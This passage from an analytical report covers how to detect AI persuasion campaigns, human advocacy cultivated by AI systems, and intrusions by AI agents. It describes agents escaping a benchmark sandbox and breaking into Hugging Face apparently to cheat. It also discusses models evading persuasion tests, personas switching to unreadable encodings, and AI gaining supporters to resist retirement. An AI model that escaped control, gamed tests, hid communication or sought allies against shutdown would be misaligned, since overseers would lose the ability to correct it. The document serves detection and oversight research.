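Personalized replies earned a delta 18 percent of the time, generic replies 17 percent, and replies from a model trained on the forum's own successful comments 9 percent, compared with a human baseline of 3 percent. These rates cover only 478 of the 1,061 posts the researchers replied to, because they excluded posts that were no longer on the forum. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, which is under 8 percent per comment. The two counts are not directly comparable, since one thread can contain several comments, but the lower figure is a reason to be cautious about the claim that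 AI was up to six times as persuasive as people. The accounts also posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), so nobody can separate the effect of the arguments from that of the invented experiences.

For detection, how the experiment came to light matters more than its success rate. The draft claims that no user ever voiced suspicion that AI had written the comments. The forum's moderators learned of the experiment in March 2025, when the researchers contacted them as a disclosure step in their ethics approval. The moderators told members the following month in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). By then Reddit had removed some of the accounts for breaking its terms of service, but 13 were still active. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against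 Researchers* quotes Reddit's chief legal officer as saying that the company did not know about the experiment until afterwards. Reddit had caught individual accounts without recognizing the operation behind them. The researchers have since decided not to publish, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025).

### What companies see in their own records

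Accounts that post varied text may still share devices, internet addresses or payment cards, which the platform can check. If a campaign uses a commercial AI model, the company that runs the model also has the instructions the campaign gave it. Several takedown reports from 2025 describe such campaigns.

In April 2025 Anthropic reported that a firm selling influence to political clients had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to manage more than 100 social media accounts across four campaigns. Claude wrote material and decided when each account should comment, like or share. Tens of thousands of real accounts interacted with the network, but none of its posts went viral, and the operators seemed to prefer slow, lasting engagement. In June 2025 OpenAI described an operation, probably of Chinese origin, that used ChatGPT to write posts and replies to them, so that the posts seemed to have an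 audience. The operators also used ChatGPT to draft performance reviews of their work. Meta reported in May 2025 that it had removed 658 Facebook accounts aimed at Romania, along with networks from Iran and China, before any of them built a real following.

People directed all these operations, so the cases are mainly examples of the ordinary causes that an analyst must rule out before suspecting an AI system of acting for itself. They are also a biased sample, because companies can only report the operations they caught. The British AI agent that used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer comes closer to acting for itself, since nobody had asked it to do that. But a campaign against one person is much too small to detect with any method that looks for dense clusters of accounts.

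An AI company's records can't reveal persuasion by a model running on somebody else's hardware, and even a small model can be persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) took Llama 3.1-8B, a freely downloadable model small enough to run on a laptop, and trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade best. Choosing replies this way raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 percentage points to 9, at least as large as that of one version of OpenAI's much bigger GPT-4o. A misaligned system that had copied itself onto outside servers could persuade people without its developer seeing the conversations.

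### Outsiders' access to platform data

Much of the early research on coordination relied on Twitter, which used to give academics cheap access to vast numbers of posts. The company ended free access in 2023. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, which many researchers and journalists used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Researchers must apply for access to its replacement, the Meta Content Library.

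The European Union has gone furthest in requiring platforms to share data with researchers. Its Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give qualifying researchers access to public data. Since 29 October 2025, researchers who pass a regulator's vetting can also request data that is not public, if they need it to study systemic risks in the EU. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. It had already reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok on similar grounds. American researchers have no comparable right under federal law. Access in late 2026 therefore depends on where a researcher works, what the study is about and how quickly a regulator approves it.

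An application process for data is better suited to studying past campaigns than to detecting current ones. Continuous monitoring needs live data, and only the platforms have it for private signals such as shared devices. Outside researchers and the government offices that track influence operations therefore depend on the platforms. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that platforms will voluntarily search hard enough, because fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in advertising money. They want mandatory detectors with public audits, and a network of independent groups to publish verified incident reports. They also warn that a government could abuse such mandates to punish platforms it dislikes.

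### How small a change a poll can detect

A poll doesn't depend on finding the accounts, or on there being any. Its weakness is precision. Suppose that half the public supports a policy and that two polls, some months apart, each ask 1,000 randomly chosen people about it. The standard error of the difference between the polls, which is the typical size of a gap that arises purely from who happened to answer, is:

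√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000) = 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points

By convention, analysts take a gap seriously when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or about 4.4 points here, because chance alone produces one that large only 5 percent of the time.

Real changes also slip through. If opinion has truly moved by 4.4 points, the measured gap will fall short of the threshold about half the time, and if it has moved by 2 points, two polls of 1,000 will notice only about one time in seven. Statisticians call the chance of noticing a real change the power of a test, and they usually aim for 80 percent. The number of people needed in each poll for 80 percent power is:

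n = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

where d is the change, written as a fraction. Halving the change that analysts want to detect quadruples the number of people they must ask.

| True change in opinion | People needed in each poll |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,600 |
| 2 points | 9,800 |
| 1 point | 39,000 |
| Half a point | 157,000 |

Actual polls are less precise than this, because pollsters have to give some respondents extra weight to make the sample resemble the population. Imagining the Digital Future (2025), a research centre at Elon University, reported a margin of error of 5.1 points for a poll of 500 Americans who had used language models, where the simple formula gives 4.4. The weighting had multiplied the variance by 1.37, a factor known as the design effect. With the same design effect, detecting the 2-point change would require about 13,400 people per poll.

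Local persuasion is even harder to detect with a national poll. In a country with 50 districts of equal size, a poll of 1,000 people reaches about 20 in each. A 10-point swing in one district moves the national figure by 0.2 points, and a pollster would have to question nearly a million people each time to detect that. Polling only the affected district would take about 400 people each time, but the pollster would have to know which district to poll.

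Re-interviewing the same people makes a shift easier to detect because fixed differences between them cancel out. If answers in the two rounds have a correlation of 0.8, a panel of about 2,000 people can detect the 2-point change. However, some people drop out, and those who remain may start to think differently about the questions because they keep being asked them.

### From a movement to its cause

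Analysts rarely have only two polls, and a long series lets them combine many small hints. They can use a change-point test, which estimates whether and when a series shifted to a new level. A simple version is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up how far successive polls lie above the baseline:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − μ − k)

Here x(t) is the latest poll, μ is the baseline, and k is a small allowance that keeps ordinary random variation from accumulating. The analyst raises an alarm when S passes a threshold chosen beforehand, and keeps a second sum for movements in the other direction. A standard textbook setting is a k of half a standard error and a threshold of five standard errors. The test then gives a false alarm about once in 465 polls and takes about ten polls, on average, to detect a lasting shift of one standard error. For polls of 1,000 people, that is a shift of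 1.6 points, and if the polls are monthly, detection takes about ten months on average. An analyst tracking 100 questions monthly would also get two or three false alarms a year from sampling error alone.

A slow campaign might produce a drift instead of a jump. If opinion moves by half a point a month, a straight line fitted to six monthly polls of 1,000 people would reveal the drift only about a quarter of the time. With twelve polls the chance is about 97 percent, but by then opinion has moved 5.5 points, the lead time has been used up, and an election may have already taken place.

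After an alarm, analysts have to look for ordinary causes. They can start with the survey itself, since new question wording or a switch from telephone to web can move results by several points. They can then check news events, prices, advertising and changes in party leaders' positions. The timing of a change-point narrows this search by ruling out anything that happened later. Comparing groups also helps, because a shift confined to one platform's users is more suspicious than one that appears everywhere. But those users differ from other people and may simply have reacted differently to the same news. None of these checks identifies an AI system as the cause. Opinion often moves for ordinary reasons, so an unexplained shift is weak evidence of AI persuasion by itself, and is mainly useful for choosing which topics and accounts to examine more closely.

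### Surveys that AI systems can answer

Polls also depend on real people answering them. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood reports building an AI agent that fills in online surveys while keeping a consistent human persona. It passed 99.8 percent of standard attention checks, the trick questions that survey firms use to weed out careless or automated respondents. Westwood also calculated that 10 to 52 fake responses, at about five cents each, would have been enough to change which candidate led in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US election.

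That result depends on the polls having been very close. If a share f of respondents are fakes who all give the same answer, and the real public is evenly split, the fakes move the result by f ÷ 2. In a poll of 1,000 people, 40 fakes would move the result by 2 points, and 88 would move it by 4.4 points, enough to look like a real change. A misaligned system could also have its agents pose as respondents and keep giving the old answers, to hide a shift it had caused.

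Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that Westwood's paper and two later ones overstate their case and treat separate risks as one. They published the reply themselves after the journal that had printed Westwood's paper rejected it. One of them works for Prolific, a company that supplies online survey participants, and another used to advise it. Despite these ties, the objection has some force, because showing that an agent can pass as human does not show how many respondents are agents. To estimate that, a survey firm could compare open online samples with panels that it recruits by sending letters to randomly chosen home addresses. Such panels are harder to flood with agents, which cannot simply sign up. If opinion shifts in the open sample but not in the panel, contamination is a more likely explanation than a real change in opinion.

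### How far AI can move opinion

Experiments on persuasion give an idea of how large a shift to look for. In a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 76,977 people in the UK each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models and rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o, moved people almost 12 points on average. Conversations shifted opinions 41 to 52 percent more than a 200-word message from the same model. Instructing models to fill their arguments with facts and evidence helped more than any other strategy tested. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average, so looking for unusually personal messages may be a poor way to detect AI persuasion.

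A second study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026), compared AI with skilled human persuaders. It included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether their partner was a person or a machine. In most groups, the human persuaders competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. The debaters included four world champions who had helped choose the topics.

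| Human persuaders | AI's lead over them, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| The debaters after coaching against the AI | 4.1 |

AI lost its lead when the researchers limited it to human length and speed. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without those limits and about 12 with them. Inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones, and people could barely tell when a partner was making things up. Many confident, detailed claims in a conversation may therefore be a sign of AI persuasion at full strength. A system could avoid showing this sign by slowing down, and still be as persuasive as a coached champion while holding thousands of conversations at once.

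AI also persuaded people to give money. After a conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Those who talked with AI about the charity Save the Children gave 21.3 pence more than people who had chatted about something else, while those who talked with professional fundraisers about the charity gave 6.6 pence more. The sums were tiny, but a persuasion-led route would eventually need people to act as well as agree.

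### Effects outside the experiment

The effects would probably be smaller in ordinary life. The participants in both studies were paid volunteers, and in the second they gave the persuader a median of 14 minutes of attention, which few people would give a stranger with a political message. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments in 2018 and estimated that campaign contact and advertising in US general elections had an average persuasive effect of zero. Schroeder and colleagues note that Russia's 2016 influence operation on Twitter had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and that 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of its content.

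The effects of persuasion also fade. In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants from their second study, most of them about ten months after the conversation. AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a statistically undetectable 0.4. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months.

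On these figures, if 15 percent of adults had one such conversation with an AI that always argued for the same side, average opinion would move by about 2 points at first and about 0.3 points ten months later. Detecting the initial shift would require polls of thousands of people, and detecting the remainder would require hundreds of thousands. The comparison is rough, because polls usually report the share of people who agree, while the experiments measured how strongly they agreed. Fading makes persuasion harder to detect as well as less dangerous.

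The sceptics are probably right about single conversations, but their evidence is weaker for a system that people talk to every day. Hackenburg and colleagues name repeated exposure as an open question. The Zurich experiment is some evidence that AI can persuade people outside paid studies, but its subjects had gone to the forum to ask for counter-arguments. An AI system might also have little need to shift average opinion. It could gain a few thousand organized supporters while failing to persuade almost everyone else, and the change would hardly show in a national poll.

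### One model and millions of private conversations

The hardest case for both detectors is a chatbot that influences real users, with no fake accounts involved. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week. If one popular model's answers slightly favoured some view, it could influence all its users separately and in private. These conversations would produce no public posts to collect, and any posts the users later wrote would be sincere. There would also be no links between accounts to measure, because the users are real people who don't know one another. Critch and Russell's story of an email assistant that leaves its users a little more distrustful each year is an example.

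The shift would also be hard to detect with a poll. If 30 percent of adults use the model and it moves each of them by 3 points, national opinion shifts by 0.9 points, and detecting that takes polls of almost 50,000 people. Comparing users with non-users would show a larger difference, but it would be less reliable evidence of the model's effect, because the opinions of people who choose a particular chatbot might have changed differently even without it.

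Testing the model directly avoids both problems. Researchers can randomly assign people to discuss an issue with it and measure how far their opinions shift, without waiting for the effect to appear in the population. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx did this with 4,088 Americans, 65 policy proposals and six leading models, and found substantial influence. Their benchmark compares this influence with how opinion changed in four earlier Deliberative Polls, where a cross-section of the public discusses an issue with balanced information. A model's influence is less worrying if it shifts opinion in the same way as careful discussion.

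Repeating such a test for every new version of a model would create a baseline. A version that began pushing people in one direction on, say, AI regulation would then stand out within weeks, long before a national poll could show the shift. The test covers only the topics its designers include, and it would miss a model that detected the experiment and did not push people during it. Developers, who alone hold the real conversations, could check for this by comparing a sample of them with test conversations on the same topics.

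## People who campaign or work for AI systems

A few thousand organized supporters would hardly show in a national poll, but they could do things for an AI system that it cannot do itself, such as vote, own a building or go to court to stop its developer from switching it off. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, argues that an AI agent that hires people gains their physical abilities, such as driving a car or moving objects. Unpaid supporters add political weight, which companies and legislators may consider when they decide what to do with a model.

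An AI agent can invent supporters, as one did when it pressured a software maintainer under false names, but real supporters are harder to dismiss. They campaign to keep a model running, found groups for AI rights, repost what a chatbot writes, run errands for agents, or argue for a system inside the company that built it. Most of them probably have ordinary reasons, so treating such activity as a warning sign can easily put innocent people under suspicion.

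### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, which had been the default for 451 days. Within hours users were posting petitions and farewells under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back as an option. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced the model's final retirement, and it retired the model on 13 February despite the largest wave of posts so far.

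Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 English-language posts that 381 accounts made in the first nine days. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 percent described relying on it for work. Of the posts that complained of losing a choice, 28 percent used the language of rights, compared with 15 percent of other posts. Among the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced", the share was 52 percent. The numbers are small, but the sudden removal appears to have helped turn private disappointment into a protest.

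The larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), covers 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages between August 2025 and March 2026. Of these posts, 27,560 contain at least one specific demand, and many contain several.

| Demand | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain its decisions and answer for them | 46% |
| Restore or keep access to GPT-4o | 42% |
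| Stop altering how the model behaves | 21% |
| Give users control over which model they use | 20% |
| Stop portraying users as delusional, addicted or fake | 13% |
| Respect the rights and welfare of people or AI | 12% |
| Give fair notice and an adequate replacement | 12% |
| Preserve the model long term or release it for independent use | 4% |

These shares are rough. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model at issue, to sort the posts, and has so far checked only how it classified users' reasons, in a sample of 200 posts. It is also unclear from the studies how much of the text people wrote themselves. Lai kept automated accounts in the sample, and Wu did not try to infer who the users were.

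Some observers worry about the attachment itself. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model optimized for emotional attunement can influence users until they actively oppose its retirement. The model does not have to plan this, because some people will fight to keep a model that a company has trained to please them.

People also protest changes to products that nobody suspects of recruiting supporters, which gives a baseline for protests of this kind. Lai describes how users of the companion app Replika grieved in 2023 when the company removed erotic role-play, and how social media users have campaigned against unwelcome changes under hashtags such as #RIPTwitter.

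### Groups that speak for AI systems

The United Foundation for AI Rights (UFAIR) considers itself the first rights group led by AI. Crouse's *Debate About AI Rights and Welfare Includes Concerns About Mental Health Risks* (2025) reports that Michael Samadi, a Texan businessman, founded it in December 2024 after conversations with a GPT-4o chatbot he called Maya. According to Futurism's *Everybody Hurts*, the group claims three human members and seven AI members that run on GPT-4o, and says it formed at the AIs' request. ITC.ua reports that the chatbot produced all or part of many of the group's blog posts. UFAIR's press release *AI Rights Group Issues Global Warning* (2025) warned that technology companies were about to delete named AIs, and quoted Maya as a co-founder.

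Libero's *Sì, le IA hanno una coscienza* describes Samadi spending up to 18 hours a day on the cause and campaigning against the retirement of models such as GPT-4o. This resembles the first stage of the LessWrong scenario in which an AI builds a social movement, except that UFAIR advertises the AI's role. UFAIR also has only three human members, so it is far from a mass movement.

Other advocates campaign for AI models in general, not for a particular one. In late September 2026 an anonymous programmer published an "AI torture chamber", which gives language models a mathematical pattern associated with descriptions of pain so that they produce expressions of agony. Hawking (2026) argues in *'Torturing' LLMs Is Not Real* that pain requires consciousness and that AI models are not conscious. The petition *End Torture, Humiliation, and Coercive Abuse in AI Interactions. Set Ethical Standards*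 asks policymakers and AI companies for general rules on such experiments. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty Toward Claude* (CubicleZombie, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic banned sustained, needless cruelty towards its Claude models, acknowledging that there is no evidence Claude can suffer but arguing for precaution.

### Users who spread a chatbot's messages

Lopez (2025), in the LessWrong post *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, describes a stranger kind of support. Lopez went through hundreds of accounts, possibly thousands, mostly on Reddit, and found many that followed a similar course. In April 2025 the user would report having "awakened" ChatGPT, and in May would introduce the resulting persona to Reddit with a long manifesto in the chatbot's words. By June the user was working on a project with the persona, and by July the chatbot might be writing almost every comment on the account. Many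 of these personas produced mystical writing about spirals, so Lopez calls them Spiral Personas.

The users spread personas with two kinds of text. A "seed" is a prompt meant to bring out a similar persona in somebody else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few, and about half worked, even on GPT-5. A "spore" stores information about a particular persona so that its user can revive it in a new conversation or on another company's model. Some users and their personas also campaigned for AI rights, which Lopez considers legitimate and mostly honest. In one case, two personas whose users were passing messages between them switched to an encoding that people cannot read at sight, so the users may no longer have known what they were passing on.

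Lopez compares all this to parasitism and points out that a biological parasite need not intend anything. A persona that happens to make people copy it would likewise spread, whether or not any AI system has a goal. Lopez considers this the most likely explanation but does not rule out a deliberate first attempt at takeover.

The evidence has large gaps. Lopez searched by hand and did not draw a random sample, so the post can't be used to estimate how common the pattern is. Lopez also found few full transcripts, and without them it is often impossible to tell whether the user or the chatbot suggested an idea first. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) has actual conversations. In one, a user asked a chatbot for a message and pasted it into several chats to preserve the chatbot's personality.

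The timing is better evidence. Lopez found that cases were almost nonexistent before January 2025, surged at the start of April shortly after an update to GPT-4o, and declined after OpenAI removed the model in August. This pattern is consistent with a cause in the model itself, but it does not show whether the model had a goal or merely flattered people who were open to mysticism.

A commenter on the post suggested misguided altruism as a simpler explanation, since people who believe that a chatbot is a sentient being in distress would naturally post its messages. The commenter compared Lopez's approach to describing Christianity as a text that infects its hosts, without mentioning what Christians believe. Lopez replied that many users also enjoyed the sense of importance the chatbot gave them, and that a host's good motives do not make a parasite harmless. *Persona Parasitology*, a later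 post, notes that the talk of parasites had mostly been descriptive and asks what the comparison predicts.

The commenter's explanation, that people post out of altruism, is the better one. But their altruism doesn't show where the belief came from, and an AI system recruiting helpers would benefit from finding altruists.

### People hired for errands

Paid helpers don't need to have any beliefs about AI. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for tasks such as taking a photograph or attending a meeting. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) collected the 303 tasks publicly listed on 20 February. The median pay was $25 per worker, and the tasks had attracted 50,953 applications.

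Ninety-nine of the tasks, or 33 percent, came through channels designed for software. A person can also use these channels or tell an agent exactly what to post, so AI agents did not necessarily decide to post these tasks. Some automated posts may also have come through the ordinary website. One of the cases most suggestive of an agent making the decision was an account named "Cursor Agent", apparently a coding assistant, that was handing out parts of a larger job.

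Workers had no reliable way to tell who was hiring them. The site labelled the poster as human in 300 of the 303 cases, including all 99 that came through software channels. Each worker also saw only a description of the task, not its purpose. An odd errand will usually come from a busy person with an AI assistant, and a single task rarely gives a worker reason to think otherwise. The website and its payment providers could see more, because they can check whether one account is hiring many people for tasks that make sense only together. Mehta and Deshkumar found that seven simple screening rules would have flagged 52 tasks as possible abuse, with one false positive, but that the site had no such screening.

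### Supporters inside AI companies

An employee who delayed a model's retirement, loosened its restrictions or copied its weights could help it more than thousands of outsiders. The best-known insider to take a system's side is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who said publicly in June 2022 that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. He said LaMDA had asked for a lawyer and that he had invited one to his house to talk to it. Google suspended him and then dismissed him for breaking its confidentiality rules. Lemoine acted openly and seems to have been sincere.

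Some people's jobs now include taking a model's interests seriously. Libero, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that companies such as Google DeepMind and Meta are adding philosophers and ethicists to their teams. Opinions inside the companies differ. Wu reports that in November 2025 a member of OpenAI's technical staff called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon.

An employee's opinions are therefore a poor indicator. Actions that bypass the company's rules are a better one, such as making an unapproved copy of a model's weights or granting a shutdown exemption that nobody can justify. Even these actions can have harmless causes, since researchers often need old models for comparison.

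### Personhood bills and ordinary lobbying

A system with legal personhood would need fewer human allies. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) distinguish natural personhood, which a being has because of what it is, from juristic personhood, which the law gives to companies for convenience. They think current AI systems qualify for neither, and that almost any right granted to AI would begin a slide towards human disempowerment. Their nearest example is Delaware, which they say is exploring a type of company run entirely by an AI agent. Such an agent would in practice have a company's rights without anyone deciding that it was conscious.

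Most state bills take the opposite position. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine US states that have introduced or enacted laws against AI personhood, consciousness or moral status. Idaho passed one in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Oklahoma's House of Representatives approved a bill 94 to 2 in March 2026. Tennessee's legislature passed another that spring, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026). AI Law Wiki's *Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) says the governor signed it, though The Regulatory Review still listed it as pending in June.

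The sponsors are mostly worried about liability. Cody Maynard, who wrote the Oklahoma bill, says he wants to prevent companies from blaming an AI system for a car crash (Public Radio Tulsa, *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, 2026). A Kentucky lawmaker is similarly concerned that criminals who use AI could blame it for their crimes (Buczek, *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*, 2026).

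Businesses also oppose some of these bills for ordinary reasons. A Missouri bill would declare AI nonsentient and make owners or users responsible for the harm it causes. KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026) reports that the state Chamber of Commerce objected because unclear definitions could invite lawsuits and drive away investment. An analyst who treated opposition to such bills as a sign of AI influence would have wrongly flagged the Chamber.

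Industry lobbying usually has a named client with a financial interest in the outcome. That interest can conflict with keeping a particular model running, as it did when OpenAI retired GPT-4o over its users' objections. But a company that wanted to escape liability might welcome some form of AI personhood, and so might a misaligned system. The company's lobbying would then be no evidence about the system, because the company's own motive is enough to explain it.

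### Tests for cultivated advocacy

Cultivated advocacy is advocacy that an AI system has encouraged for its own benefit. Investigators could start by checking who wrote the campaign's texts, but chatbot authorship is weak evidence. Chatbots wrote much of the material that UFAIR and Lopez's users published, but people now use chatbots for all sorts of writing, and campaigners posting in a second language have an obvious reason to want help. Knowing who first raised the subject would tell investigators more. A chatbot that brought up its own retirement unprompted and suggested a petition would be a much stronger sign than one that corrected a petition's grammar. Outsiders can't tell which happened from the petition alone, though the user and the developer may have a record of the conversation.

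Long contact with one model is easier to establish, because campaigners often talk about it, but it is nearly useless as evidence by itself, since people seldom campaign for a product they have never used. Suppose that 95 percent of the supporters in a cultivated campaign were long-term users, and 90 percent in an independent one. The likelihood ratio would be 95 ÷ 90, or about 1.06, which would barely change the odds that a campaign was cultivated. Comparing models would help more. If one model's users campaign far more than equally devoted users of its rivals, something about that model is probably responsible, though it may only be that people find it more likable.

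Investigators can also ask whether a campaign's demands would help one particular model survive. Much of #Keep4o fits this pattern, while the torture-chamber petition does not. But any customer campaign to keep a product would fit it too, so the details of a demand can be more revealing. To exist without OpenAI, GPT-4o would need someone to preserve or release its weights, yet only 4 percent of the #Keep4o posts that made a demand asked for anything like this. The posts read more like customer complaints than a model's plan for survival. If Lopez is right that the persona matters more than the model beneath it, this test checks for the wrong thing, because a persona can move to another model through a spore, without a campaign.

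Money would be better evidence if investigators could trace it. A group would deserve questions if it could not name its funders or if its funds came from an account controlled by an AI agent. But small groups often have no published accounts because a founder pays for everything, and donors to unpopular causes may want privacy. Stanford CodeX's directory entry *United Foundation for AI Rights* gives no funding figure for UFAIR, which is not unusual for a small non-profit. Payment in cryptocurrency isn't suspicious by itself either. Thirteen of the 303 tasks on RentAHuman used it.

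Members may also fail to disclose AI involvement. Secrecy is most concerning when an organization denies that an AI played a role and its own records show that one did, but people have good reasons to keep quiet about using a chatbot. Lopez found that ordinary Reddit forums quickly shut down posts from Spiral Personas, and #Keep4o campaigners objected to being called delusional or fake. UFAIR announces its AI members, so it is unlikely to be a covert operation, although a chatbot could still have persuaded someone to start an open campaign.

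Three of these results tend to occur together: long contact with a model, AI-written texts and demands for the model's survival. Someone who talks to one model every day is also likely to write with it and to want it to continue, so investigators who counted the three as independent signs would badly overstate their case.

Developers could avoid much of this difficulty by testing the model itself. They could run thousands of simulated conversations with lonely, admiring or mystical users and count how often the model's replies request help to keep it in service, discourage switching to a successor or propose a campaign. The results could show whether the model tends to cultivate campaigns, without anyone reading a campaigner's posts, but would not prove that it cultivated any particular one. As with persuasion tests, developers could repeat the experiment for each new version, though a model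 might recognize the test.

### Whether to monitor advocates

People can regard these groups as an early sign of dependence without believing in a plot. If enough users protest whenever a company withdraws a model, dangerous models also become harder to withdraw. OpenAI took only days to reverse its first decision to withdraw GPT-4o, and the model stayed in ChatGPT for about six more months. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, thinks belief in AI consciousness is also dangerous. Prensa Libre's *Por qué creer que la IA tiene conciencia y sentimientos*, which carries a BBC article, reports his argument that models taught to think they have feelings and rights could become harder to control.

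On the opposing view, some advocates may be right. Anthropic calls the moral status of its own model deeply uncertain, and The Regulatory Review argues that laws against AI personhood are premature because they permanently settle a question that is still being researched. Supporters of AI welfare in the BBC article also think that treating AI well would make the world safer. If a future system could suffer, the first people to say so would probably resemble today's campaigners, who have long experience of one model and want to protect it. A monitoring programme that treated those traits as suspicious would make others less likely to listen to such people.

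Monitoring would also harm people whether or not AI can suffer. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the US Supreme Court ruled that Alabama could not force a civil rights organization to disclose its membership lists, because doing so would deter people from joining. Several of the tests above require similar information, such as members' private conversations and donors' names. Some of the #Keep4o posts that Lai quotes mention anxiety or depression, so an investigation could expose medical details as well as political opinions.

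Most of the people such a programme accused would probably be innocent. If one advocacy group in 1,000 is cultivated, and the tests flag 90 percent of cultivated groups and 20 percent of independent ones, they would flag about 220 independent groups for every cultivated one. Nobody knows the real rates, but 20 percent could easily be too low, because ordinary enthusiasm triggers three of the tests.

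The civil-liberties objection is strong enough to rule out routine government monitoring of advocates. It is much weaker against testing models, screening the tasks that agents post, or investigating a specific act such as the theft of weights. Dependence can also be measured without naming anyone, for example by recording how long each model stays in service after its planned retirement date, and why, since some delays would just be good customer service. Lai recommends giving users archives, optional access to old models, and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. If companies did this routinely, fewer people would have a reason to protest, and a campaign that continued anyway would be more informative.

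## Intrusions carried out by AI agents

An intruder in a computer network leaves traces in private records, unlike campaigners for an AI system, who mostly post in public. Until 2026, anyone planning to look for an AI intruder had to reason mainly from the habits of human hackers. In July 2026, AI agents broke into a company's systems although nobody had told them to. The company they attacked and the company that ran them have both published timelines, so outsiders can check which signs appeared, when they appeared, and who could have acted on them.

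### From a log entry to a culprit

Computers keep logs, which are dated records of events such as logins, file transfers and commands. A large company's machines write too many entries for anyone to read, so security software compares them with rules or a baseline of normal activity and raises an alert when something looks wrong. Elastic, a company that sells such software, recommends watching for four events on servers that process files from strangers: a server starting a command line or downloader it doesn't normally need, a program collecting passwords or access keys, somebody using those keys in an unusual way, and a program contacting an unusual internet address.

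Each event also has innocent causes, so analysts look for several related alerts, a practice called correlation. Suppose a company has 1,000 servers, and each of the four alerts goes off by mistake on 1 percent of days on each server. Staff then get about 40 false alerts a day. Checking only servers with at least two different alerts on the same day reduces this to about four false alarms a week, and requiring three reduces it to one about every eight months. In practice such clusters are more common, because a routine software update can set off several alerts at once.

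Once correlated alerts reach a person, investigators work out how the intruder got in, which machines it reached and what it took. Attribution, or establishing who was responsible, usually comes last. The victim's logs contain account names and internet addresses, but intruders mostly use ones that belong to other people.

Dwell time is how long an intruder is present before being discovered. The security firm Mandiant reported a global median of 11 days for the intrusions it investigated in 2024. The median was 10 days when victims discovered the intruder themselves and 26 days when an outsider told them. These figures exclude intrusions that nobody discovered, so the true median is probably longer.

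### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a benchmark called ExploitGym that asks an agent to find and exploit flaws in software. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and inferred that Hugging Face, which runs a website for publishing AI models and datasets, might hold material about the test. They then broke into Hugging Face, apparently to cheat.

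| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | One team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | Alert about agents probing OpenAI's internal network | OpenAI's on-call staff |
| 5 July | Alert after an internal service fails | OpenAI's security responders |
| 9 July | First action that Hugging Face later recovered | Apparently nobody |
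| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems | Unclear; Hugging Face's software produced signals during the attack |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access | Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | The public, but not who was responsible |
| 19 July | Alert about unusual account activity at OpenAI | OpenAI's security responders |
| 20 July | The two companies connect their investigations | Both companies |
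| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible | The public |

In August, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) showed the scale of the attack. Two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack, and their activity peaked on 11 July.

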